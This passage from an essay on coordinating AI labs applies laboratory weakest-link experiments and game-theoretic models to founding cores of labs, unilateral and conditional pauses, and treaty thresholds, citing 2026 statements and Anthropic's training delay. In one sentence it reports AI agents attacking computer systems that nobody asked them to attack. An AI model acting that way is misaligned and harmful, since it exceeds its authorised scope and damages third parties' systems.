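Timing may matter as much as the choice of remedy. Leaders and disapproval both worked better when introduced in the first round than after a collapse, and an early bonus worked better than a late one. Labs that waited for a disaster before agreeing on penalties might not get another chance to coordinate.

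## Can a large cooperating group be grown from a small one?

Many large firms coordinate well, although a dozen strangers in a laboratory almost never do. Weber suggests that this is partly because few firms start large. Two founders can easily come to expect high effort from each other, and the people they hire later can see how the firm already works. Weber tested this idea by growing laboratory groups from 2 players to 12.

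### Weber's growth experiment

Each growth session had 12 students and lasted 22 rounds of the seven-level game, with c at one half. Two students played alone for the first five or six rounds. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone received at the start.

In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the same room as the players and saw the group's minimum after every round, and the players knew this. In three other sessions, they waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds. All waiting students earned a fixed amount per round. The controls were the five groups that Weber started at 12 players, all of which fell to 1.

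The table shows the average minimum at each stage of growth.

| Session | Entrants knew the record | 2 players | 3 players | 4–6 players | 7–11 players | First round with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 3 | Yes | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3 |
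| 6 | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 7 | Yes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 9 | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 10 | No | 5.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 11 | No | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 12 | No | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Three of the nine informed groups kept a minimum of 7 throughout their growth and for at least two rounds at the full size of 12 players. One other group held a minimum of 5 and another held 3, so five of the nine held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size.

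Growth failed in the other four informed groups. Three had a minimum of 1 by the time the twelfth player joined, and the fourth fell to 1 soon afterwards. Even these groups kept their minimum above 1 until they had at least nine players, which is better than earlier groups that started with eight or more.

Across all 12 growth sessions, 24 of the 34 drops in the minimum choice came in a round when the group grew. In session 1, the players came to expect the minimum to fall by one with each new arrival, and several lowered their choices in advance. Players can therefore learn from their group's history to expect the minimum to fall when the group grows.

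The uninformed groups did much worse. All three had dropped below 7 by the time they had four players and reached 1 by the time they had eight. In each group, at least six of the ten entrants chose a number below 7 on their first turn, so the failures can't be attributed to one unusually cautious person.

The experiment's main weakness is its small number of sessions. Weber counted each session once and compared the minimum choices in the fourth round at full size. The informed groups did better than the controls, with a one-tailed p-value of about 0.1, which is too high to rule out chance. Counting every student's choice separately gives a much lower p-value, but students in the same session react to the same events, so their choices aren't independent.

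Earlier experiments make the result more convincing. Adding the 14 earlier groups of eight or more players to the five controls gives 19 groups that started large, none of which ever had a minimum of 7, the highest effort. If growth made no difference, all three successes would fall among the nine grown groups less than 3% of the time. However, this comparison combines different experiments, and a minimum of 7 was chosen as the criterion for success after the results were known.

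The evidence that entrants need to know the record is also suggestive. All three uninformed sessions took place at Carnegie Mellon University, where two informed sessions with the same growth schedule both reached 12 players with a minimum of 7. A split this clean among five sessions would occur by chance one time in ten.

### Why the record matters

Weber explains the results with a version of Crawford's learning model that allows for new players. Every entrant starts with a beginner's guess, which an informed entrant adjusts towards the group's last minimum before playing and an uninformed entrant plays unchanged. Weber also assumes that an uninformed entrant makes everyone's choices less predictable, because the existing players know that the entrant hasn't seen the group's earlier results.

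If all entrants are informed, the model predicts higher effort in a group grown from a small one than in a group that started at the same final size. It also predicts higher effort in groups that grow more slowly.

Slow growth also means that players face fewer strangers at once. When c is one half and 12 strangers start together, a player needs each of the 11 others to be 94% likely to choose 7. If one newcomer joins 11 experienced players who are each 99% likely to choose 7, an existing player needs the newcomer to be only 55% likely to choose it. If three newcomers join nine such players at the same time, each newcomer has to be 82% likely to choose 7.

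Managers may not see the need to grow a group slowly. Weber describes a follow-up experiment in which a participant acted as manager and decided when to add players. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 players with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that having a manager wait for the right conditions before each addition may work better than following a fixed timetable.

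### Entrants with a history of failure

Weber's entrants had never played the game before they joined. But new members of real groups often come from places where people made little effort, and they may expect the same from their new group.

In *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, Salmon and Weber (2017) created one group that coordinated well and another that coordinated badly, then let people move from the second to the first. Some sessions allowed free movement, while others admitted one entrant per round or required an entry exam. Both restrictions helped the successful group stay coordinated, though for different reasons.

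Slow entry can help even when players have a selfish reason to make less effort. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, used a public-good game in which each player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. They paired the two highest contributors from each set of six people and put the other four in a separate group. After several rounds, the four joined the pair, either all at once or one every second round. Cooperation collapsed almost immediately when they joined all at once, but lasted much longer when they joined gradually.

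In a third version, the members of the growing group voted on how many people to admit. They cooperated well but stopped admitting people before all six had joined, and on average they earned no more than the groups that had grown too fast. People who had just joined opposed further growth most strongly.

Merging two whole groups is riskier. *Fehr (2011)*, in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, had groups of three play a weakest-link game for ten rounds, then combined a more successful group with a less successful one. Each group learned the other's minimum effort from the last round. Without communication, most merged groups ended up with low effort.

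Most members of the less successful groups responded to their new partners' better record by raising their effort in the first round after the merger, but about 20% didn't raise it and about 30% raised it by only one step. Under the weakest-link rule, this was enough to hold back everyone else. Fehr also reports that Knez and Camerer had merged pairs of small groups in 1994, and that 80% of the merged groups fell to the lowest effort. These appear to be the groups of six in Weber's table of earlier experiments, so the merger, as well as their size, may have contributed to their failure.

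Letting players announce their intended effort solved the problem in most merged groups. In some sessions, players had to vote on whether to pay a small fee for this, and only about half voted in favour. Support was 69% among players whose effort before the merger had been below the median and 36% among those above it. People who had always coordinated easily apparently didn't expect difficulties. Groups that could communicate earned more than those that couldn't, even after paying the fee.

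Large groups can also form without anyone managing their growth. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave or merge groups in a weakest-link game where larger groups could earn more. In most communities, large groups with efficient outcomes came to dominate. They grew from small "seed" groups whose members seemed to share a norm of making the highest effort and not panicking when the group's minimum effort briefly dipped. Players who doubted the norm at first eventually followed it too.

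### Raising the stakes instead of the group size

Another way to start small is to include everyone from the beginning but ask for little at first. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 256 participants, mostly students, in Beijing. In each round, the members of a group of four each chose between contributing a set number of points, the stake, and contributing nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone didn't, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

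The main experiment had 18 groups on each of three schedules. The stake was the same for all of them from the seventh round on:

| Stakes | Groups in which everyone contributed in round 7 | Groups in which everyone contributed in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start (usually 14 points) | 17% | 17% |
| 2 points for six rounds, then a jump to the high stake | 33% | 33% |
| Rising by 2 points a round, from 2 to 12, then the high stake | 67% | 61% |

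In the first round, more than 90% of players contributed when the stake was low, and about 60% did when it was high. If four players choose independently, a 90% contribution rate gives the group a 66% chance of success, while a 60% rate gives it a 13% chance. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, so these first choices had a lasting effect.

Groups lost much of their early progress when the stake jumped from 2 to 14. The share of players contributing fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40 points. When the stake rose gradually, more than 90% of the groups that succeeded in one round succeeded again in the next, so most of the failures were in groups that had already failed when the stake was tiny.

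The confidence that players gained from gradual increases in the stake did not last when they joined new groups. After 12 rounds, Ye and colleagues mixed the players into new groups at the high stake. In the first round after mixing, 86% of those who had experienced gradual increases contributed, compared with 74% of the others. The difference disappeared in the next round, once players saw that their new groups were failing.

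### A founding core of labs

For AI developers, the equivalent of Weber's first pair would be a small core of labs that accept strict safety rules and later admit others. Even the four labs closest to the frontier may be too many to start with, since most groups of three in experiments failed to reach the highest effort.

Starting with two leading labs that take the danger seriously would be safer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are one possible pair, because the heads of both have acknowledged the risk of a disaster and the companies already do business with each other. However, Anthropic might find it hard to challenge Google, one of its main suppliers, over a safety failure. A lab head's statements about risk are also weak evidence of how much delay the lab would accept.

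Labs that might join later would need a record of the core labs' conduct as clear as the minimum on Weber's board. For each major model, it should show whether every core lab had completed the agreed tests before using or releasing it, and how long each had waited when it found a problem. A published safety plan isn't enough, because it only describes intentions. Independent auditors could publish the weakest result among the core labs at regular intervals, so that all the labs saw it at the same time. The most persuasive entries would be those showing that a core lab kept the rules when it had a strong commercial reason to break them.

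Audits can be wrong, and a false alarm could start a collapse if the other members immediately relaxed their own standards. The core would need time to investigate a bad result before responding. Yang and colleagues' finding about brief dips suggests that successful groups need this patience. However, an audit can also reveal a real violation that calls for a quick response.

The experiments support admitting one lab at a time and waiting after each admission until the record is good again. Writing the entry conditions in advance could help the group avoid both growing too fast, as Weber's managers did, and refusing to grow, as the voters in Ranehill and colleagues' experiment did. For example, the core could commit to considering another lab after three clean audits in a row.

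Growing a group this way could take a long time. Most of Weber's groups followed a growth schedule that reached nine players in the sixteenth round. If each round were a major model release and a lab made one every three months, growing from two labs to nine would take nearly four years. If the rounds were monthly audits, it would take 15 months. Most estimates put the leading Chinese labs only four to nine months behind the frontier, so on either timetable, labs still outside the core could develop today's most dangerous capabilities before their turn to join.

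If American and Chinese labs each formed a core, joining the two would resemble one of Fehr's mergers more than gradual growth. Before combining, the two sides should therefore agree on what they will do. The more successful side might see less need for such talks, as the players with good records did.

### Outsiders who don't wait

The most important difference between Weber's experiment and AI development is that the students waiting to join his group earned a fixed amount and could not lower the minimum of those already playing. AI labs outside a cooperating core keep developing more powerful systems, and if one of them can cause a global catastrophe, its carelessness already affects the core's members.

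If someone outside Weber's first pair could also set the minimum and chose 1, each member of the pair who chose 7 would lose 30 cents. The pair would never have the successful rounds that make a small group confident. The core labs might still build a good record of keeping their promises, but their sacrifices would not yet have made them safe.

The situation is less discouraging if each lab poses an independent risk. Suppose nine labs each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one is then 63%. If two labs each reduce their risk to 1%, that chance rises to 68%, so the pair benefits even if no other lab follows. If all nine did the same, it would rise to 91%.

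Labs outside the core can also choose to stay out, whereas Weber's waiting students joined on a set schedule. A lab that stays out can use the core's caution to catch up or get ahead, so excluding it wouldn't protect the core.

If the American and Chinese governments could control their own labs, the two governments could form the core of the group. This core would resemble a fixed pair and leave fewer developers outside, though people running published models could still cause some kinds of harm.

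Labs could also begin with joint work that outsiders can't spoil, such as sharing confidential reports of near-accidents within a core. This is itself a weakest-link problem, because one member who leaks the reports can destroy the others' willingness to share, but a lab outside the core has nothing to leak. Members could start with minor incidents and move on to more sensitive ones, as in Ye and colleagues' gradual schedule. This would give them experience of relying on each other. But going from sharing reports to delaying a valuable model would be a large step, and in the Beijing experiment a sudden jump in the stake broke up many groups that had been succeeding.

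The frontier race also starts with a large group. Weber notes that his results don't show how a large group stuck at low effort can recover. The two managers who recovered did so by starting again with fewer players, but nobody can make the other AI labs stop development while two labs learn to trust each other.

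## Can one lab's pause bring the others along?

A lab can't make its rivals pause, but it can pause, or offer to, and hope that they follow. An unconditional pause continues regardless of what the rivals do. A trial pause starts at once and ends after a set time if nobody joins. A conditional pause starts only if every named rival agrees to pause too.

If nobody follows, an unconditional pause can make the lab lose its place in the race, a trial pause delays it by the length of the trial, and a conditional pause leaves it no worse off. All three offers become less effective as the number of rivals grows, but for different reasons.

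### How more rivals weaken each offer

An unconditional pause removes rivals' doubt only about the lab that pauses. That is all the doubt in a two-lab race, but in a weakest-link game with nine players, each rival still has to worry about seven others. The pause also gives no reason to join to a rival that wants to win, since the lab will stay paused either way.

A trial pause is worthwhile if enough rivals are likely to follow. If the danger depends on the least careful lab, every rival has to follow. Each may also wait for another to move first, and if the pause has a public end date, they know how long they need to outlast it.

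A conditional pause gives every named rival a veto. If seven out of eight agree, the pause doesn't take effect, and the eighth can demand concessions for its signature. A lab that doesn't want to slow down can also safely make the offer if it expects another lab to refuse. If every lab promises to stop on March 1 provided that all the others make the same promise, they all stop, whereas promises to stop once the others have stopped would leave every lab waiting for the rest.

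The table illustrates these effects for labs that decide independently. The second column is for a weakest-link game with an effort cost of one half. The third is for a trial in which the lab loses a fifth of what it would gain if everyone paused. The last is for a case where each rival is 80% likely to accept.

| Labs in the race | Unconditional: reliability a rival needs from each other active lab, before and after the pause | Trial: how likely each rival must be to follow | Conditional: chance that every rival accepts |
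|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% before, no doubt left after | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 71% before, 50% after | 45% | 64% |
| 9 | 92% before, 91% after | 82% | 17% |

### An unconditional pause in a race of three

Gan calculated what would happen if one of three racing labs cut the share of its computing power spent on capability research to the very low level that a common rule would set. Its two rivals would cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule applied to all three labs.

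Most of that fall comes from removing the paused lab's share of the hazard. Each lab creates a third of the hazard in this model, so that alone would lower the risk to about 60%, even if the rivals changed nothing. The rivals' response lowers it by only about three more percentage points. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, that response delays the rivals from 18 months to about 20, because halving research spending doesn't come close to doubling the time needed and computing power keeps growing. The paused lab would take 69 months.

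The paused lab would also lose commercially. With its rivals 49 months ahead, its chance of winning the prize, which makes up half of the industry's value, would fall from 33% to about 1%. The table multiplies each lab's expected share of the industry's value by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, using Gan's inputs. It leaves out discounting, which would make the long delays look worse.

| Labs that slow down | Chance of catastrophe | Value to a lab that slows down | Value to a lab that doesn't |
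|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | No such lab | 8% |
| One | 57% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 6% | 31% | No such lab |

A lab that pauses alone ends up slightly worse off, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. If all three labs slowed down, each would expect almost four times as much as in the race. The labs therefore share a strong interest in a common rule, but each would prefer another lab to go first.

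Adding labs weakens the effect further. If rivals don't respond, one lab's complete stop lowers the risk from 53% to 31% in Gan's two-lab race, from 75% to 60% with three labs, and from 81% to 71% with four.

These results depend on the assumed prize, and Gan warns that rivals' responses will not necessarily reinforce a lab's restraint. Because each lab's research share is fixed for the whole period, no lab can reward a rival's pause by joining it later or punish a rival that breaks its promise.

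### When a leader can afford to wait

Labs can do both in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where disaster threatens only while the leader's AI is above the rising safety level. One possible equilibrium works as follows:

- The firm that is behind always races.
- The firm that is ahead advances to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.
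- Once the two are level, both pause, unless they are already so far above the safety level that they race instead.

In this model, only the most advanced AI creates danger, so when the leader pauses, the danger stops growing for both firms, at least until the follower catches up. A follower that paused would lose ground without making anyone safer. The leader can resume once its lead is gone.

Whether firms behave this way depends on the risk. Of the two patterns, only racing can last when the risk is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria, so two firms may race even though both would be better off if they held back together.

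Suppose two firms' profits would each grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 6% a year if both kept to the safety level. Both would then be better off holding back together if racing carried a disaster risk equivalent to more than 4% a year. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the firms are more patient.

Secrecy makes breaking a pause more tempting, because a firm that can use a new system internally for months before its rival finds out can build a larger lead. This is a reason to give outsiders access to a lab's unreleased models as well as its public ones.

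With a third firm, the leader's pause would probably be shorter, because it would last only until the nearest rival caught up. If each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 months behind, the nearest is on average six months behind with one rival, four months with two, and about six weeks with eight. Two firms that had drawn level could also both hold back until the third passed them. If they then raced to punish it, they would end their own restraint too. Fudenberg and Koh's results for two firms don't show how often three firms would avoid this.

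### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a worried lab should stop by itself. The debate started with *Against SURA*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He used SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries must stop regardless of what others do, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

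Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He groups the alternatives as Plan C, under which the outcome depends partly on whether safety-minded companies are still in the lead. His best argument is that if those companies stop, less careful ones take the lead, and humanity is worse off if the race continues, which he thinks is more likely. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of Alexander's essay but accepts that a large share of the good outcomes may come from Plan C.

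The strength of this argument depends on how the labs' risks combine. Suppose three labs are equally likely to build the first powerful AI, and that one has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe while the others have 20% each. If only the first system can cause a catastrophe, the chance of survival falls from 85% to 80% when the careful lab stops. If each lab poses an independent risk, the chance of survival rises from 61% to 64%, because one fewer lab could cause a catastrophe.

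In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that caution takes money and time, which only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. Decker says that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and companies would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a pause. Irving recommends that a lab announce it has stopped capability research and decide for itself what the pause covers. The lab would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The pause would be a trial, and the lab would resume training if its rivals didn't pause, so failing to persuade them wouldn't take it out of the race.

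Irving argues that companies are not always more willing to promise a pause on the condition that others pause too than to pause unconditionally. The conditional promise can seem easier to get because the company doesn't have to pause if its rivals refuse. But it requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. For example, a rival might halt its largest training runs but continue small experiments, and somebody would have to decide whether that counted as a pause. A company that pauses unconditionally can start without settling this.

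A trial pause raises the same problem later, when the lab must judge whether its rivals have followed. But by then the lab will have seen how they reacted to a real pause, which is better evidence than their answers about a hypothetical one.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the plan includes a way for the pausing lab to resume. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The remaining question is how much of its lead a lab should give up. If a careful lab leads by three months, a complete stop of six weeks could use up half its lead. That may be worthwhile for a fair chance that others will join, but not for a very small one.

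A drawback of Plan C is that it can encourage racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that a plan for the good companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead for safety, is in practice a plan to race. A company that sees itself as the careful one has a reason to speed up, and if several companies see themselves this way, they all speed up. Alexander's argument therefore depends on having an independent way to tell which labs are careful.

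### What the labs offered in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not offer to slow down alone themselves.

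John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Each lab could see from the statement that senior people at its rivals were worried too, but the statement was much weaker evidence that those rivals would slow down.

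Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, with a different condition for each:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
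2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs the whole industry, and some of it needs government support because coordination between competitors can raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic offered transparency unconditionally, but its support for slower progress depended on others. Amodei outlined the second step without specifying which companies would have to join, how fast they would move or when they would start, so a rival couldn't put it into effect just by accepting.

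Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. On September 29, their companies signed the White House accord on safety audits, along with Anthropic, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. The lab that signed as xAI is listed in the table as SpaceXAI.

| Lab | What it or its leaders supported | Condition | Steps since |
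|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the lab | None | Began working with evaluators |
| Anthropic | Slower progress | Coordination among labs, with government support | Delayed one training run and adopted a short waiting period |
| OpenAI | Amodei's call for pacing | Coordination, as in Amodei's plan | Signed the accord |
| Google DeepMind | Amodei's call for pacing | Coordination, as in Amodei's plan | Google signed the accord |
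| SpaceXAI | Amodei's call for pacing | Coordination, as in Amodei's plan | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Its chief scientist signed the July statement | An international effort to develop the tools | Signed the accord |

The evaluators are the best example so far of one lab's step spreading. Anthropic committed to them in mid-September, and by the end of the month the accord recommended similar steps across the industry. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused this, since the government was involved and OpenAI's incident had given everyone a reason to act. Evaluators are also a much smaller burden on a lab than falling months behind, so other labs may copy this step more readily than a pause.

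Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. Hiring could help spread a pause in the same way if enough researchers refused to join labs that kept racing. But a rival that gained customers and a technical lead from Anthropic's pause would have a reason to accept losing some recruits.

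### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the post, points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is part of what Irving recommends.

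Anthropic's delay doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so it doesn't reward a rival for joining. It is also much weaker than an unconditional pause, since it depends on Anthropic's own standards and other capability research continues. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Amodei calls a six-week delay in starting a large training run very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. His estimate is much shorter than six weeks because a lab can keep improving its methods and existing models while it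 waits.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's estimates suggest that waiting periods matter more than the training delay, if labs keep to them throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
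|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but a rival that reads them would still have little reason to treat the six-week delay as proof that Anthropic will accept a large sacrifice. Rivals also had little time to respond, because Anthropic announced the delay only after it had begun. Events in the first days of December are therefore not enough to show whether other labs will follow.

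### Doubts about motives

Rivals are more likely to join a pause if they think it is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A leader gains if everyone stops where they are, so followers have a reason to distrust the offer even if the leader means it. Others suspect that the warnings about AI are meant to advertise the product or to get governments to shut out smaller competitors.

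Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or higher. This is good evidence that the concern is real, but a rival can't tell from it how much money a particular lab will give up because of that concern.

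A delay would be more convincing if the lab had more to lose from it, and Anthropic had more to lose by the end of November. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it now has many new shareholders who may object to falling behind competitors.

The same doubts arise between countries. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help each side learn about failures but doesn't commit either to slow down. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development under this plan, as slowly as it could without losing the lead.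 This is a trial pause by a government rather than a lab, so fewer rivals have to follow. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States could therefore gain time for negotiations by pausing alone, but not nearly enough to solve the safety problem without China.

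## Can an agreement work without every lab and state?

An agreement has a legal threshold, the number of members that must join before its rules take effect, and a physical threshold, the number that must follow the rules before the danger falls. Negotiators choose the legal threshold, but the physical one depends on the technology. A threshold design is an arrangement that takes effect, or yields its benefit, once k of n players take part.

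Suppose six members each have an independent 90% chance of joining and complying. All six do so 53% of the time, at least five 89% of the time, and at least four 98% of the time. Asking for only four members therefore seems to turn a coin toss into a near certainty. But the improvement is real only if the agreement can tolerate a defector:

| Members needed to start | Members needed for safety | Agreement starts | Agreement starts and works |
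|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 53% | 53% |
| 4 | 6 | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 98% |

In the second row, the agreement is in force but useless 45% of the time, and its members still bear the disadvantages of restraint. In the third, enough members are willing 45% of the time, but they can't start because a clause requires all six.

Some dangers have no sharp physical threshold, so an agreement can be worth having even if one lab stays out. If six labs each have an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 74%. If five of them agree to reduce their risk to 1% each, the chance rises to 90%, and if all six do, it rises to 94%.

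### When fewer players are enough

In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos, Souza and colleagues (2009) generalised the stag hunt to groups that can succeed without all their members and in which each extra participant adds to the benefit. Like De Jaegher, they modelled a large population in which the more successful behaviour spreads.

Suppose each member of a group of six can contribute one unit. If enough members contribute, the group receives four times the total and splits it equally among all six. When the group needs four contributors, cooperation spreads if at least 52% of the population starts out cooperating, but it stops spreading at 82%. Above 82%, a player's group is too likely to reach four contributors without them, in which case their own contribution returns only 0.67 units to them. When the group needs all six, cooperation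 spreads to everyone, but only if it starts above 76%.

A lower threshold therefore makes cooperation easier to start but harder to extend to every player. The trade-off is worthwhile in this example, since random groups reach four contributors 92% of the time once cooperation has settled at 82%. But *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) shows that, with an intermediate threshold, cooperation cannot last if the cost of contributing is above a critical level. If the benefit is fixed, that level is 35% of the benefit when four of six players must contribute and 41% when five must.

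Pacheco and colleagues also found that evolution can run in the opposite direction when the whole population is about as small as one group. This matters for AI, where a handful of labs make up the entire population. All of them get the same level of safety, so a lab that doesn't restrain itself always does better than one that does. If labs copied their most successful rival, restraint would disappear even from a group in which it was working.

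### Experiments with one to four contributors

Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, kept the group at four players and varied the threshold, which was the number of contributors needed for everyone to receive a benefit, from one to four. Each player chose whether to contribute. Players met new partners in every round and played eight rounds at each threshold. In the main version, contributing cost 40% of the benefit. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, added two versions in which most players had lower costs.

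The table shows how often groups would succeed at the contribution rates observed, if players chose independently.

| Contributors needed | Cost 40% of the benefit | Costs 22.5% to 30% | Costs 10% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| 2 | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 78% |
| 4 | 36% | 83% | 75% |

People contributed more when the group needed more contributors. In the 40% version, the average contribution rate rose from 36% when one contributor was enough to about 78% when all four were needed. That increase was too small to make up for the harder target, so groups succeeded less often with each additional contributor required. In the second version, groups did better when they needed everyone than when they needed three, because nobody could leave the work to the others. When everyone was needed, each type of player contributed at least 93% of the time.

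Players whose choice determined whether the group succeeded in one round were also more likely to contribute in the next. An agreement that makes each member's importance obvious may have a similar effect.

These results look much better than the collapse in the 1990 experiments, but the groups were small. Bolle (*A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, 2017) estimates that when all four members were needed, about 75% of people always contributed, 20% contributed two-thirds of the time and 5% never did. With that mix, a random group of four would succeed 61% of the time and a group of ten 29%. Bolle and Spiller also cite an experiment by Feltovich and Grossman in which 37% to 45% of players contributed, whether the group had two members or seven. At a rate of 40%, a pair would succeed 16% of the time and a group of seven almost never.

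### Why free riding keeps treaties small

No world government can force a state to keep a treaty, so in the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties states would keep anyway. In his theory, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 1, and each cut brings every country a benefit of 0.3. No country gains by acting alone. Three acting together would each receive only 0.9 for a cost of 1, but four would each receive 1.2. A treaty with four members is therefore stable, because if one leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver loses its net gain of 0.2. With five members, any one of them would do better to leave, because the other four would keep cutting and the leaver would save 1 while losing only 0.3.

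The stable size depends on the benefit, and it moves in an unhelpful direction:

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten took part | Share of that gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 20% |

In this model, every country joins a treaty only when there is little to gain. Adding countries doesn't help either, since the stable number of members in the middle row would still be four in a world of a hundred countries.

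The model describes a sum game, in which the outcome depends on the parties' combined effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the outcome depends on whichever party does least, so no party benefits from free riding. If negotiators design an agreement to survive defectors, the incentive to free ride returns, because a party can defect and still benefit from the others' compliance.

### Minimum participation clauses

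A minimum participation clause sets how many members must join before anyone has to do anything. If the ten countries in the middle row adopt a clause requiring all ten, it turns a game in which everyone wants to free ride into a stag hunt. A country that signs risks nothing until the others have signed, and if the other nine have signed, the last country gains 2 by joining and gets nothing by refusing.

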